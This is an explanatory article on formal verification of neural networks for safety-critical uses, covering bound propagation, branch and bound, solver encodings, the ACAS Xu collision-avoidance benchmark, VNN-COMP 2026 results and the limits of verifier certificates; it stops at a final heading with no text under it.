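# Formal verification of neural networks in safety-critical systems, and whether the verifiers can be trusted

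## What is a neural network verifier, and how does it reach a verdict?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as required for every input in a stated range. Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A verifier instead analyzes the network's arithmetic, so a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Neural network verification is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove or disprove that software or hardware is correct. Demand for these proofs comes mainly from safety-critical systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance or obstacle detection in cars, where a wrong output can injure people.

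*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) credits a 2001 paper by Zakrzewski with the first method for verifying neural networks, which handled networks with a single hidden layer. Progress was slow, and a 2010 approach mentioned in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) was tested on networks with six neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 neurons each, which were prototypes for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The field has held a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools.

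### The network and the question

The networks that verifiers handle best are feed-forward ReLU networks. Numbers enter at the input layer and pass through one layer after another to the output. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, adds a constant, and so arrives at a number z. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Training has already settled the weights by the time a verifier starts work, so the whole network amounts to one long, explicit formula. The formula has a convenient property: once it is clear which neurons are active, the output is a linear function of the input. Almost everything below depends on that. (Several current tools also accept smooth activation functions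 such as the sigmoid, by bounding them with straight lines.)

The requirement to prove, the specification, has two parts: an input region C and a condition on the outputs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write it in the usual form:

for all x in C, h(x) > 0

Here h runs the network on x and combines its outputs into one number, which is positive when the output is acceptable. One number is enough even for complicated requirements. Bunel and colleagues show that conditions joined by "and" or "or" reduce to the minimum or maximum of several such numbers, which extra layers at the end of the network can compute.

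The most common specification is local robustness, the property that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. Here h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The region C is usually an l-infinity ball of radius ε around a known input, which contains every input whose components each differ from the original by at most ε. For an image, all the pixels may change at once, each by up to ε. This ball is shaped like a box, so it can be described with simple linear constraints.

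Even a small box contains far too many images to test one by one. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and moving each pixel only to the top or bottom of its allowed range already gives 2^784 images. A verifier can still determine whether any image in the box changes the classifier's answer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) checked one digit classifier with ε = 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. For 4.38% of the test images, they found a change within this limit that altered the answer, and for the rest they proved that no such change exists.

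An input in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, usually called an adversarial example when the network is an image classifier. A verifier can return three verdicts: the specification holds, it fails on a given counterexample, or the result is unknown, which includes running out of time. The output can mislead newcomers because most tools frame the query as a search for a counterexample. "Sat" (satisfiable) therefore means that one exists and the network has failed, while "unsat" means that none exists and the network has passed. An "unsat" or "verified" verdict is a certificate, and it is a false certificate if a counterexample does exist.

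### Two ways of being wrong

A verifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Neither property implies the other. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete. These definitions agree with those in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), though usage varies across the literature.

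SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, deliberately gives up soundness. It evaluates the network at many well-spread points, refines the most extreme ones, and returns "unsat" if the range of outputs it has observed contains no violation. It can miss a violation at a point it never evaluated, and its own description in the competition report calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Completeness is also limited in practice. Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit, a complete verifier resolves only some of its queries, just as an incomplete one does.

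Both terms primarily describe a method. A program that implements a sound method can still contain bugs, as Zhou and colleagues stress, and rounding in computer arithmetic can invalidate a proof that is correct on paper.

A false alarm, meaning a reported counterexample that is not one, is much easier to catch than the other possible error because it comes with a specific input. Anyone can run the network on that input and check the result without trusting or understanding the verifier. The organisers of VNN-COMP run each submitted counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that claims a violation.

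A false "verified" verdict is hard to detect because it covers infinitely many inputs. Running the network on a million of them could refute the verdict but never confirm it. If one tool reports "verified" and no other tool can find a counterexample, there is no ready way to tell whether the first tool is right. Some verifiers can write out their reasoning as a proof certificate for a simpler program to check, but the competition does not yet require one.

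### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = 3.5 − h1 − h2

The task is to prove that y > 0 on the whole square. The output y corresponds to h(x), and h1 and h2 name the hidden neurons. Bunel and colleagues use a very similar network as their running example.

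We can work out the correct verdict by hand first. If both neurons are active, h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. So y is always at least 1.5, and the specification holds by a comfortable margin.

That argument covered all four combinations of active and inactive neurons. For n neurons there can be 2^n combinations, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Verifiers therefore start with a method that needs less computation.

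### Bounds instead of cases

Bound propagation takes little computation. It works layer by layer, computing ranges that contain every value the neurons can take. Its simplest version uses intervals. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between −0.5 and 3.5. Because the lower end is negative, interval arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the specification, and the verdict is "unknown".

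Interval arithmetic is imprecise here because it treats the two neurons separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. For y to reach −0.5, both neurons would have to output 2 at the same time, which requires x1 = 2, outside the square.

A linear relaxation keeps that fact. Take a neuron whose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues call such a neuron unstable, because it may be active or inactive. Ehlers replaces its bent graph with the triangle that encloses it:

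h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third inequality bounds h from above by the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. Every pair (z, h) that the network can produce lies in the triangle, so the method is sound because whatever holds for the whole triangle also holds for the network.

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, and the upper line becomes h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two neurons gives

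h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel, which the interval calculation did not account for. Since x1 is at most 1, the sum is at most 3 and y is at least 0.5. This proves the specification, although the relaxation's bound is still one unit below the true minimum.

A neuron whose input range does not straddle zero is stable and needs no triangle relaxation, since it either passes z on or outputs zero. Stable neurons make large networks much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs partly because a large fraction of them were stable over the small regions being checked. A loose range in an early layer makes later ranges looser and leaves more neurons unstable.

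Current tools use a slightly different form, described in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). It keeps Ehlers's upper line but replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, h ≥ αz. The tool can set the slope α anywhere between 0 and 1 for each neuron. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for the slopes that give the tightest one.

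Lowering the constant in the example shows where bounds of this kind stop being enough.

| Constant in y | Interval lower bound | Relaxation lower bound | True minimum | Does y > 0 hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1.9 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | no |

The relaxation returns a negative bound at both 2.5 and 1.9, but the specification holds at 2.5 and fails at 1.9. A tool that treated any negative bound as a violation would therefore raise a false alarm at 2.5. The relaxation reaches −0.5 there at the input (1, 0), but running the network on that input gives 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such a point a spurious counterexample and treats its appearance as the signal to look more closely.

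### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a query into smaller queries, computes bounds for each, and continues until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. A tool can split the input region, say into x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0, or split on a neuron, treating the active and inactive cases separately. Both kinds of split shrink the ranges, and the triangles become thinner or disappear.

In the version with 2.5, the tool first splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, h1 = 0 and h2 is at most 2, so y is at least 0.5 and that half is proved. If it is active, h1 is exactly x1 + x2, but h2 is still approximated by its triangle and the lower bound on y stays at −0.5, so the tool splits this half on the second neuron. If both neurons are active, y = 2.5 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.5. If only the first is active, y = 2.5 − x1 − x2, which is also at least 0.5. All three pieces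 are now proved, so the verdict is "unsat".

The final bound equals the true minimum because no triangle is left in the pieces that determine it. The method is complete for the same reason. In the worst case, it splits on every unstable neuron, which leaves only linear problems that a standard solver can solve exactly. If 2.5 is replaced with 1.9, the same splits lead to inputs such as (1, 0). The tool runs the network on that input, gets −0.1, and reports a counterexample.

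*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states that the original query is satisfiable if and only if at least one sub-problem is. A "sat" verdict therefore needs a correct result from only one sub-problem, and running the network confirms it. An "unsat" verdict requires correct bounds on every sub-problem, and the sub-problems together must cover the whole region. Bunel and colleagues include this coverage requirement in their definition of a branching rule, under which the union of the sub-problems must equal the problem that the tool split.

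A split only helps if the bound computation uses it. Interval arithmetic cannot use the split here. Even when both neurons are constrained to be active, it still allows each of them to reach 2, so its result does not change. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how β-CROWN, a method inside the competition's winning tool, solves this problem. β-CROWN attaches an adjustable penalty, a Lagrange multiplier, to each split constraint and carries these penalties through the bound propagation. The calculation stays simple enough to run on many sub-problems in parallel on a graphics processor.

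Most research on branch and bound is about the order of splitting, which doesn't change the correct verdict but determines whether the verifier reaches it in time. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in aircraft control. For image networks, Bunel and colleagues found that splitting on neurons worked better, and some of their new methods were almost a hundred times faster than the previous best.

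### Handing the question to a solver

Another approach is to write the network down exactly, as a list of constraints, and give the list to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. For the neurons in the example the constraints are

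h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal z, so the encoding is exact. The solver returns 1.5 as the smallest y in the original network.

The encoding is closely related to the relaxation. If a may be any number between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the upper side of Ehlers's triangle. Solvers exploit this by first solving the problem with fractional values of a allowed, then branching on the variables that should be whole numbers, which is branch and bound.

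A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic constraints. Here the constraints describe a counterexample: both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the network's equations hold, and y ≤ 0. If no values satisfy them all, the specification holds. Writing each of the n ReLUs as an either-or constraint gives the solver up to 2^n cases to check, and Katz and colleagues report that this exponential growth occurs in practice.

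Their tool, Reluplex, delays splitting a neuron into its active and inactive cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classic procedure for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to differ from what its input implies. It repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits on a neuron only after repairing it too often, five times in their experiments. On the collision avoidance networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough for tightened bounds to determine which case applied to all the others.

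In Ehlers's method, a satisfiability solver guesses which neurons are active, and a linear program checks whether those guesses are possible together. If they are not, the tool identifies the few guesses that caused the conflict and records them so that the search never tries that combination again. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the 2026 competition's regular track, also learns from conflicts.

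The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) separates constraint-based methods, which are complete, from abstraction-based ones, which are approximate. This division helps readers learn the techniques, but it doesn't sort today's tools well. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Ehlers's program are both special cases of branch and bound. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and adds a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks.

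### Attack first, prove later

Proof is expensive, and there is no point in attempting one for a specification that fails in an obvious way. Verifiers therefore often begin with a quick search for counterexamples, using the same techniques that security researchers use to fool classifiers. The standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the usual update rule. Written for a search that tries to push h(x) below zero, it reads:

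new x = Π( x − s · sign(gradient of h at x) )

The gradient shows whether increasing each input component raises or lowers h. The attack moves every component by a small step s in the direction that lowers h, and the projection Π brings the result back into C if it has left. The attack then repeats these steps.

In the example with 1.9, both neurons are active at (0.2, 0.1). Increasing x1 lowers y, so a search that starts there raises x1 until it reaches 1, where y = −0.1. At (−0.5, 0.1), both neurons are inactive and y is flat, so the gradient is zero and a search that starts there never moves. The same is true across a quarter of the square. Attacks compensate by starting many times from random points, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used 100,000 starts for each example it examined.

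SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, runs PGD, then tries bound propagation without splitting, and otherwise returns "unknown". In the regular track, it was credited with 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the results count SuperSimple on 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on 24. Even so, SuperSimple came close on counterexamples and fell far behind on proofs. Most of the complexity in a modern verifier exists to produce "unsat" verdicts, which nobody can check by running the network.

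An attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists, because the gradients it follows may not lead to one. A hidden counterexample is one that is known to exist but that standard attacks fail to find. Zhou and colleagues train networks to contain hidden counterexamples so that they can test what verifiers do when the opening attack finds nothing.

### A false certificate

For the network with 1.9, the input (1, 0) gives y = −0.1, so the correct verdict is "sat". Every counterexample has x1 of at least 0.9, because h1 + h2 cannot exceed x1 + 1. The counterexamples fill about 2.6% of the square, in a strip along its right-hand edge.

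Suppose a verifier splits the square at x1 = 0.5 and, because of a bug, puts only the left-hand piece back on its list of open work. On that piece, z lies between −2 and 1.5 for both neurons, and the relaxation gives y ≥ −0.24. This bound is too weak for a proof, so the tool splits the piece again, at x2 = 0. In the upper half, where x2 is positive, the new ranges give h1 ≤ 0.6(x1 + x2 + 1) and h2 ≤ 0.2(x1 − x2 + 2). Their sum is at most 1.8, so y is at least 0.1. The lower half is a mirror image and gives the same bound. Every piece that was on the list now has a valid proof, so the list is empty and the tool prints "verified".

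All the arithmetic in that run is correct. The error is that the tool never examined one piece of the square, and the output doesn't show this. More computing time would not help, because y is positive on the part the tool did examine, with a minimum of 0.4. The verdict also looks the same as the correct one for the network with 2.5.

In this small case, running an attack first would have found the counterexample, since PGD reaches the right-hand edge from three quarters of all starting points. The tool would have returned "sat" without running the faulty code. In real tools, too, a good attack can hide the bug on easy instances. The bug then causes wrong verdicts on hard instances, where the attack misses the counterexample and the user has to rely on the proof alone.

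*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports a bug in the routine that an open-source verifier uses to simplify mixed-integer problems before solving them. The bug affected specifications under which a counterexample can take any of several forms. For such specifications, a verifier may answer "unsat" only after ruling out every form, and must answer "unknown" if any form remains unresolved. The bug appeared only under a particular combination of conditions. The researchers found it while building a set of test networks whose correct verdicts they knew in advance, and the verifier's developers accepted their fix.

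## Why do safety-critical uses call for proof, and what are verifiers asked to prove?

Engineers who build conventional avionics software write down what the software must do, then trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement is a warning sign because it may do something nobody asked for. This method works because a reviewer can read a line of code and tell what it is for. Nobody can do this with a neural network's weights, because training adjusts them all together to fit examples, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for controllers. A network may receive distance and velocity as inputs, but the numbers inside it have no readable meaning, so engineers cannot take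 it apart and reason about the pieces.

That leaves testing, which doesn't depend on understanding the weights. Its weakness is rare failures. Take the small network from the previous section and set its constant to 1.999999. The lowest output on the square is then −0.000001, so the specification fails, but only in a sliver along the right-hand edge that takes up about one four-millionth of the area. A tester who tries 1.5 million random points has a 69% chance of missing it. Branch and bound finds it after the same two splits as before. (A gradient attack would find this one too, because the slope of the output leads there, but it would miss a hidden counterexample.)

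According to Katz and colleagues, earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft. They argued that this was not enough for the neural networks about to take over that task.

### ACAS Xu

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of an impending midair collision. Its planned successor, ACAS X, differs in that its designers treat an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and compute the best advisory for each situation in advance. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, tells the aircraft whether to turn and how sharply. Its developers stored the precomputed advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified avionics hardware might not have enough memory. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

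Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine, giving the 45 combinations. The network scores each of five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, and left or right turns that are either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

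A lookup table has a finite number of entries, so an engineer could in principle inspect them all. The networks accept any real numbers within their input ranges. Testing every combination of 100 values per input would take 10 billion runs per network and would still leave the values in between untested.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks and tried to prove them with Reluplex. One is that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead is flying toward the aircraft and both are moving at more than 950 feet per second. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they tested, in a total of 7.8 hours.

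Another requirement applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network should then either repeat that advisory or report that the conflict is over. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither, and its output also differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

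ACAS Xu is still a standard benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) settled all 186 of its queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The table compares five of the requirements on the networks that Katz and colleagues originally tested.

| Requirement | Reluplex, 2017 | Leading tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks in 110 hours, 4 timeouts | proved for all 45 |
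| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | proved for 2, refuted for 34 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved for all 42 | proved for all 42 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout | refuted |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: weak left or "clear of conflict" | refuted | refuted |

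PyRAT proved the requirement in the first row in under three seconds per network, excluding startup time. α,β-CROWN took 0.4 seconds to refute the requirement on which Reluplex had timed out. Some of the speedup comes from running these tools on graphics processors, but most of the methods they use did not exist in 2017.

The 2017 and 2026 results in the second row conflict. Reluplex reported counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks in 2017, but in 2026 at least five tools proved the requirement for each of two networks. Unless the network files differ, at least one of the 2017 counterexamples was spurious. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in floating-point arithmetic and warned that this did not guarantee soundness, so rounding errors may be the cause.

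They also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network, at five distances each. Running time rose steeply with distance. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Another input was provably robust at 0.025 but had a counterexample at 0.05, so robustness can vary from point to point in the same network. The researchers concluded that engineers would have to set acceptable thresholds individually.

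### Beyond robustness

Local robustness is popular partly because anyone with a labelled image and a value of ε can write the specification without knowing the application. For the ACAS Xu requirements, someone had to decide what a collision avoidance system should do in a given situation. The 2026 competition included both kinds of specification, and the sizes and results below come from Ladner and colleagues. A query is settled if it ended in a proof or a counterexample.

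| Use of the network | What the verifier must prove | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | the right advisory in a given situation | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | robustness, monotonicity, expected ranges | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | the system stays within safe states | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
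| Stability of a drone controller | the system moves toward its target state | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Power grid operation | limited violation of physical and safety limits | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| Image classification, large network | robustness | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classification, small vision transformers | robustness | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

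The second row comes from Collins Aerospace, an avionics company that studied formal methods with the European Union's aviation regulator in the ForMuLA project. Its networks use sensor measurements from successive moments to estimate how much longer a part such as a bearing or a pump will last. Too high an estimate could leave a worn part in service. Some specifications require robustness when up to 16 inputs change by as much as 40%. Others require the estimate to fall within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

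This benchmark also tests monotonicity, the property that an output moves in the expected direction when an input changes. Checking it often means comparing two runs of the same network, so the verifier has to analyze two copies together. Katz and colleagues used the same construction to express robustness for all inputs at once rather than around a single point. It doubles the number of neurons and removes the restriction to a small region, and they managed it only on small networks. The competition's specification language has supported properties with several copies or several networks only since 2026.

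Control certificates deal with behavior over time. If a set of states contains no unsafe state, and a system that starts in the set can never leave it, the system will always be safe. A neural safety certificate is a network that describes such a set. The verifier must check both conditions across the whole bounded state space, including states far from any training example. To make this possible, the benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and a model of the system's motion into a single network. Of its 12 queries, six ended in proofs and six in counterexamples. The drone benchmark uses a related idea, a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that must keep falling until the system settles.

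The power grid networks predict how to operate generators so that supply meets demand. Each prediction has to balance power at every node and stay within the limits on line capacity, generator output and voltage. It is hard for a network to meet these constraints exactly, so the verifier has to prove that the worst violation is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Calculating the violations requires trigonometric functions, which the specification language lacked, so the designers built that calculation into the network itself.

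### How far proofs reach

The last two rows of the table show that size alone doesn't determine difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every query on a network with 138 million parameters but only 123 of 200 on transformers about two thousand times smaller. This is partly because the transformer benchmark excludes images that simple methods could already handle, and partly because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Difficulty also depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons in the region, as the previous section described.

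Large image classifiers trained without verification in mind are often not robust, so there is little to prove. Researchers therefore use certified training, which adds a term to the training objective that rewards the network for having tight, provable bounds. The resulting network's standard accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness.

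Ladner and colleagues give both numbers for six recent networks. Each network had 10,000 test images, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. An ε of 2/255 means that each color value may change by up to 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest value the true figure could have.

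| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
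| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The first network classifies about five photographs in six correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify about two in three. A person would hardly notice a change of ε = 2/255. Raising ε to 8/255 lowers standard accuracy by 26 percentage points, because the training trades accuracy for robustness. Neither result would be acceptable for a camera that detects obstacles.

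Timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but the higher upper limit, so it may be the more robust of the two even though the verifier could not prove it. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. The competition used 60 queries from this set, chosen to include many difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

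### The case for statistical guarantees

When a verifier times out, the user learns nothing about the query. A statistical method can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So 1.5 million tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below two in a million.

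Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, include a more refined technique called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the tester runs the network on n random inputs and records how close each output came to breaking the condition. If one more input is drawn in the same way, the probability that its output comes closer than all the recorded ones is at most 1/(n + 1) for any network. The NNV team says that the technique scales better to larger networks and inputs than NNV's other methods, but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

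Statistical methods have advantages besides scale. They only require running the network, so testers can use the deployed program on its actual hardware, and the results include the effects of rounding and any other differences between the mathematical network and the deployed one. The testing code is short, which leaves fewer places for bugs. Engineers also accept failure rates for physical parts such as pumps, without requiring proof that they will never break.

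Those who want proof point first to the number of decisions a network makes. A network that runs once per second makes 3.6 million decisions in 1,000 hours, so a rate of two failures per million would mean about seven failures. To support a claim of one failure per billion decisions, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure, and they would have to start again whenever the network was retrained.

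A more basic problem is that the guarantee applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Real encounters between aircraft do not follow the tester's sampling distribution, and an unusual traffic pattern could make a rare input common. The failure rate is also irrelevant when an attacker chooses the input. A proof covers every input in the region, regardless of how likely it is or who chose it.

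That argument is strongest for specifications like those of ACAS Xu, which cover whole ranges of situations in advance, and weaker for image classifiers. A certified accuracy of 66.04% is itself a statistic about 10,000 test images, so applying it to a new camera image requires the same assumption that new inputs resemble the old ones. A proof is the better evidence when a verifier can settle the query. Otherwise, a failure rate is more useful than a timeout, provided that the source of the test inputs is clearly stated and nobody presents the rate as a proof.

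### What a correct certificate leaves uncovered

A certificate applies only to its input region, which may be very small. One benchmark in the competition concerns an indoor robot that has to recognize objects when its camera moves slightly. The movements include shifts of 0.01 millimeters and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, and a moving robot would leave regions this small almost at once.

Regions can also be a poor match for what people care about. In one benchmark, a chatbot must recognize when a user asks, in any wording, whether they are talking to a machine. A verifier can't work with "any wording", so the designers generated rewordings of each question, converted them into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around the points. A certificate covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box.

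The condition on the outputs can be wrong too. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never have the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower, but Reluplex reported that 35 networks violated this. They later decided that the behavior was acceptable and left the networks unchanged. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn, they may keep doing so even though the intruder is far away.

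Something similar happened with the requirement about an intruder directly ahead. Katz and colleagues left three networks out of this check because they handle cases where the aircraft are at least a minute away from losing vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right answer. The competition checks the requirement on all 45 networks, and those three violate it. The "sat" verdicts are correct, but they are no reason to think the three networks are unsafe.

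Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens with image classifiers. A slightly altered 0 may also look like a 6, for example, and a person might not call 6 an error. The researchers classed a counterexample as a false positive if the network's answer was among the labels a domain expert would accept for the altered image.

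The researchers could not ask experts about thousands of images, so they used other classifiers instead. For handwritten digits they used nine, and counted a label as acceptable if at least three classifiers chose it. On one digit network, α,β-CROWN found 695 counterexamples, of which 48 (6.9%) were false positives by this test. The researchers then looked at the images, rejected 13 of those 48, and found another 44 false positives among the rest, for a total of 79 of 695, or 11.4%. (The paper gives the rate as 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts.) For a CIFAR-10 network, the same check found 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples, or 5.7%. The judgments are subjective and the rates come from only one network per dataset, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

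Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser specification, which allowed any label that the group of other classifiers accepted for the original image. The verifier then searched only for answers outside that set. On the same digit network, 22 of 682 counterexamples (about 3%) were false positives. But if the group wrongly accepts 7 as a label for a 1, the network can make that mistake and still receive a certificate.

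Errors of this second type, where the specification permits too much, are more dangerous because the verifier can certify a faulty network without producing a counterexample for anyone to examine. An overly strict specification does produce a counterexample, which someone can look at and dismiss. In the competition's object detection benchmark, for example, a network passes if at least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence. As described, this condition allows the network to also report objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake for no reason.

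### From the network to the whole system

Even a well-chosen specification usually covers a single run of the network. The ACAS Xu requirements describe which advisory is right in a given situation, but do not establish that an aircraft following a series of advisories avoids a collision. That depends on how the aircraft turns, what the intruder does and how each new position changes the next advisory. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested combining their method with earlier work that looked for safe regions in a table-based version of the controller.

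A controller and the system it steers together form what engineers call a closed loop. Some tools analyze the loop directly by computing all the states the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. As Daggitt and colleagues point out, these tools usually give guarantees only for a limited time, and their performance drops quickly as that time gets longer or the system more complex.

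An alternative is to split the proof in two. This approach starts with what the whole system must do and derives a requirement on the network that would be enough to ensure it. A neural network verifier proves that the network meets the requirement. People then use a theorem prover, a program that checks the proofs they write, to prove that the system is safe with any controller that meets the requirement.

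Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind can shift by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the center line is off by at most 0.25. At each step, the network receives the current reading s2 and the previous reading s1, and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. The requirement on the network is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the center line,

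|c + 2·s2 − s1| < 1.25

In other words, c has to be close to s1 − 2·s2. The numbers in the requirement follow from the model. With perfect readings, a steady wind and c exactly equal to s1 − 2·s2, the car would be on the center line at the next step. The error in the current reading counts twice and can move the car up to 0.5 units away, the error in the previous reading up to 0.25, a change in the wind up to 1, and the network's deviation from s1 − 2·s2 less than 1.25. Together these move the car less than 3 units from the center, so its next reading is within 3.25 and the requirement applies again. If the car starts at rest on the center line, the same argument applies at every step.

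The network's part of this proof is a query with two inputs and a box-shaped region, which current verifiers can handle easily. Daggitt and colleagues completed the other part in four theorem provers, and in one of them they also proved the safety of a medical device whose state changes continuously. In an earlier project of this kind, other researchers joined the two parts by hand, with no mechanical check that both used the same requirement. Daggitt and colleagues generate both versions of the requirement from a single text, which removes one opportunity for error.

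The result still depends on the model. If the wind shifts by 2 units, or the sensor fails, the proof no longer applies to the car. The result also depends on the verifier. The theorem prover checks its own part strictly, but that part holds for any controller that meets the requirement and doesn't show that this network meets it. If the verifier issued a false certificate, the car could leave the road even though every step in the theorem prover was correct.

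## How can a false certificate be detected when nobody knows the right answer?

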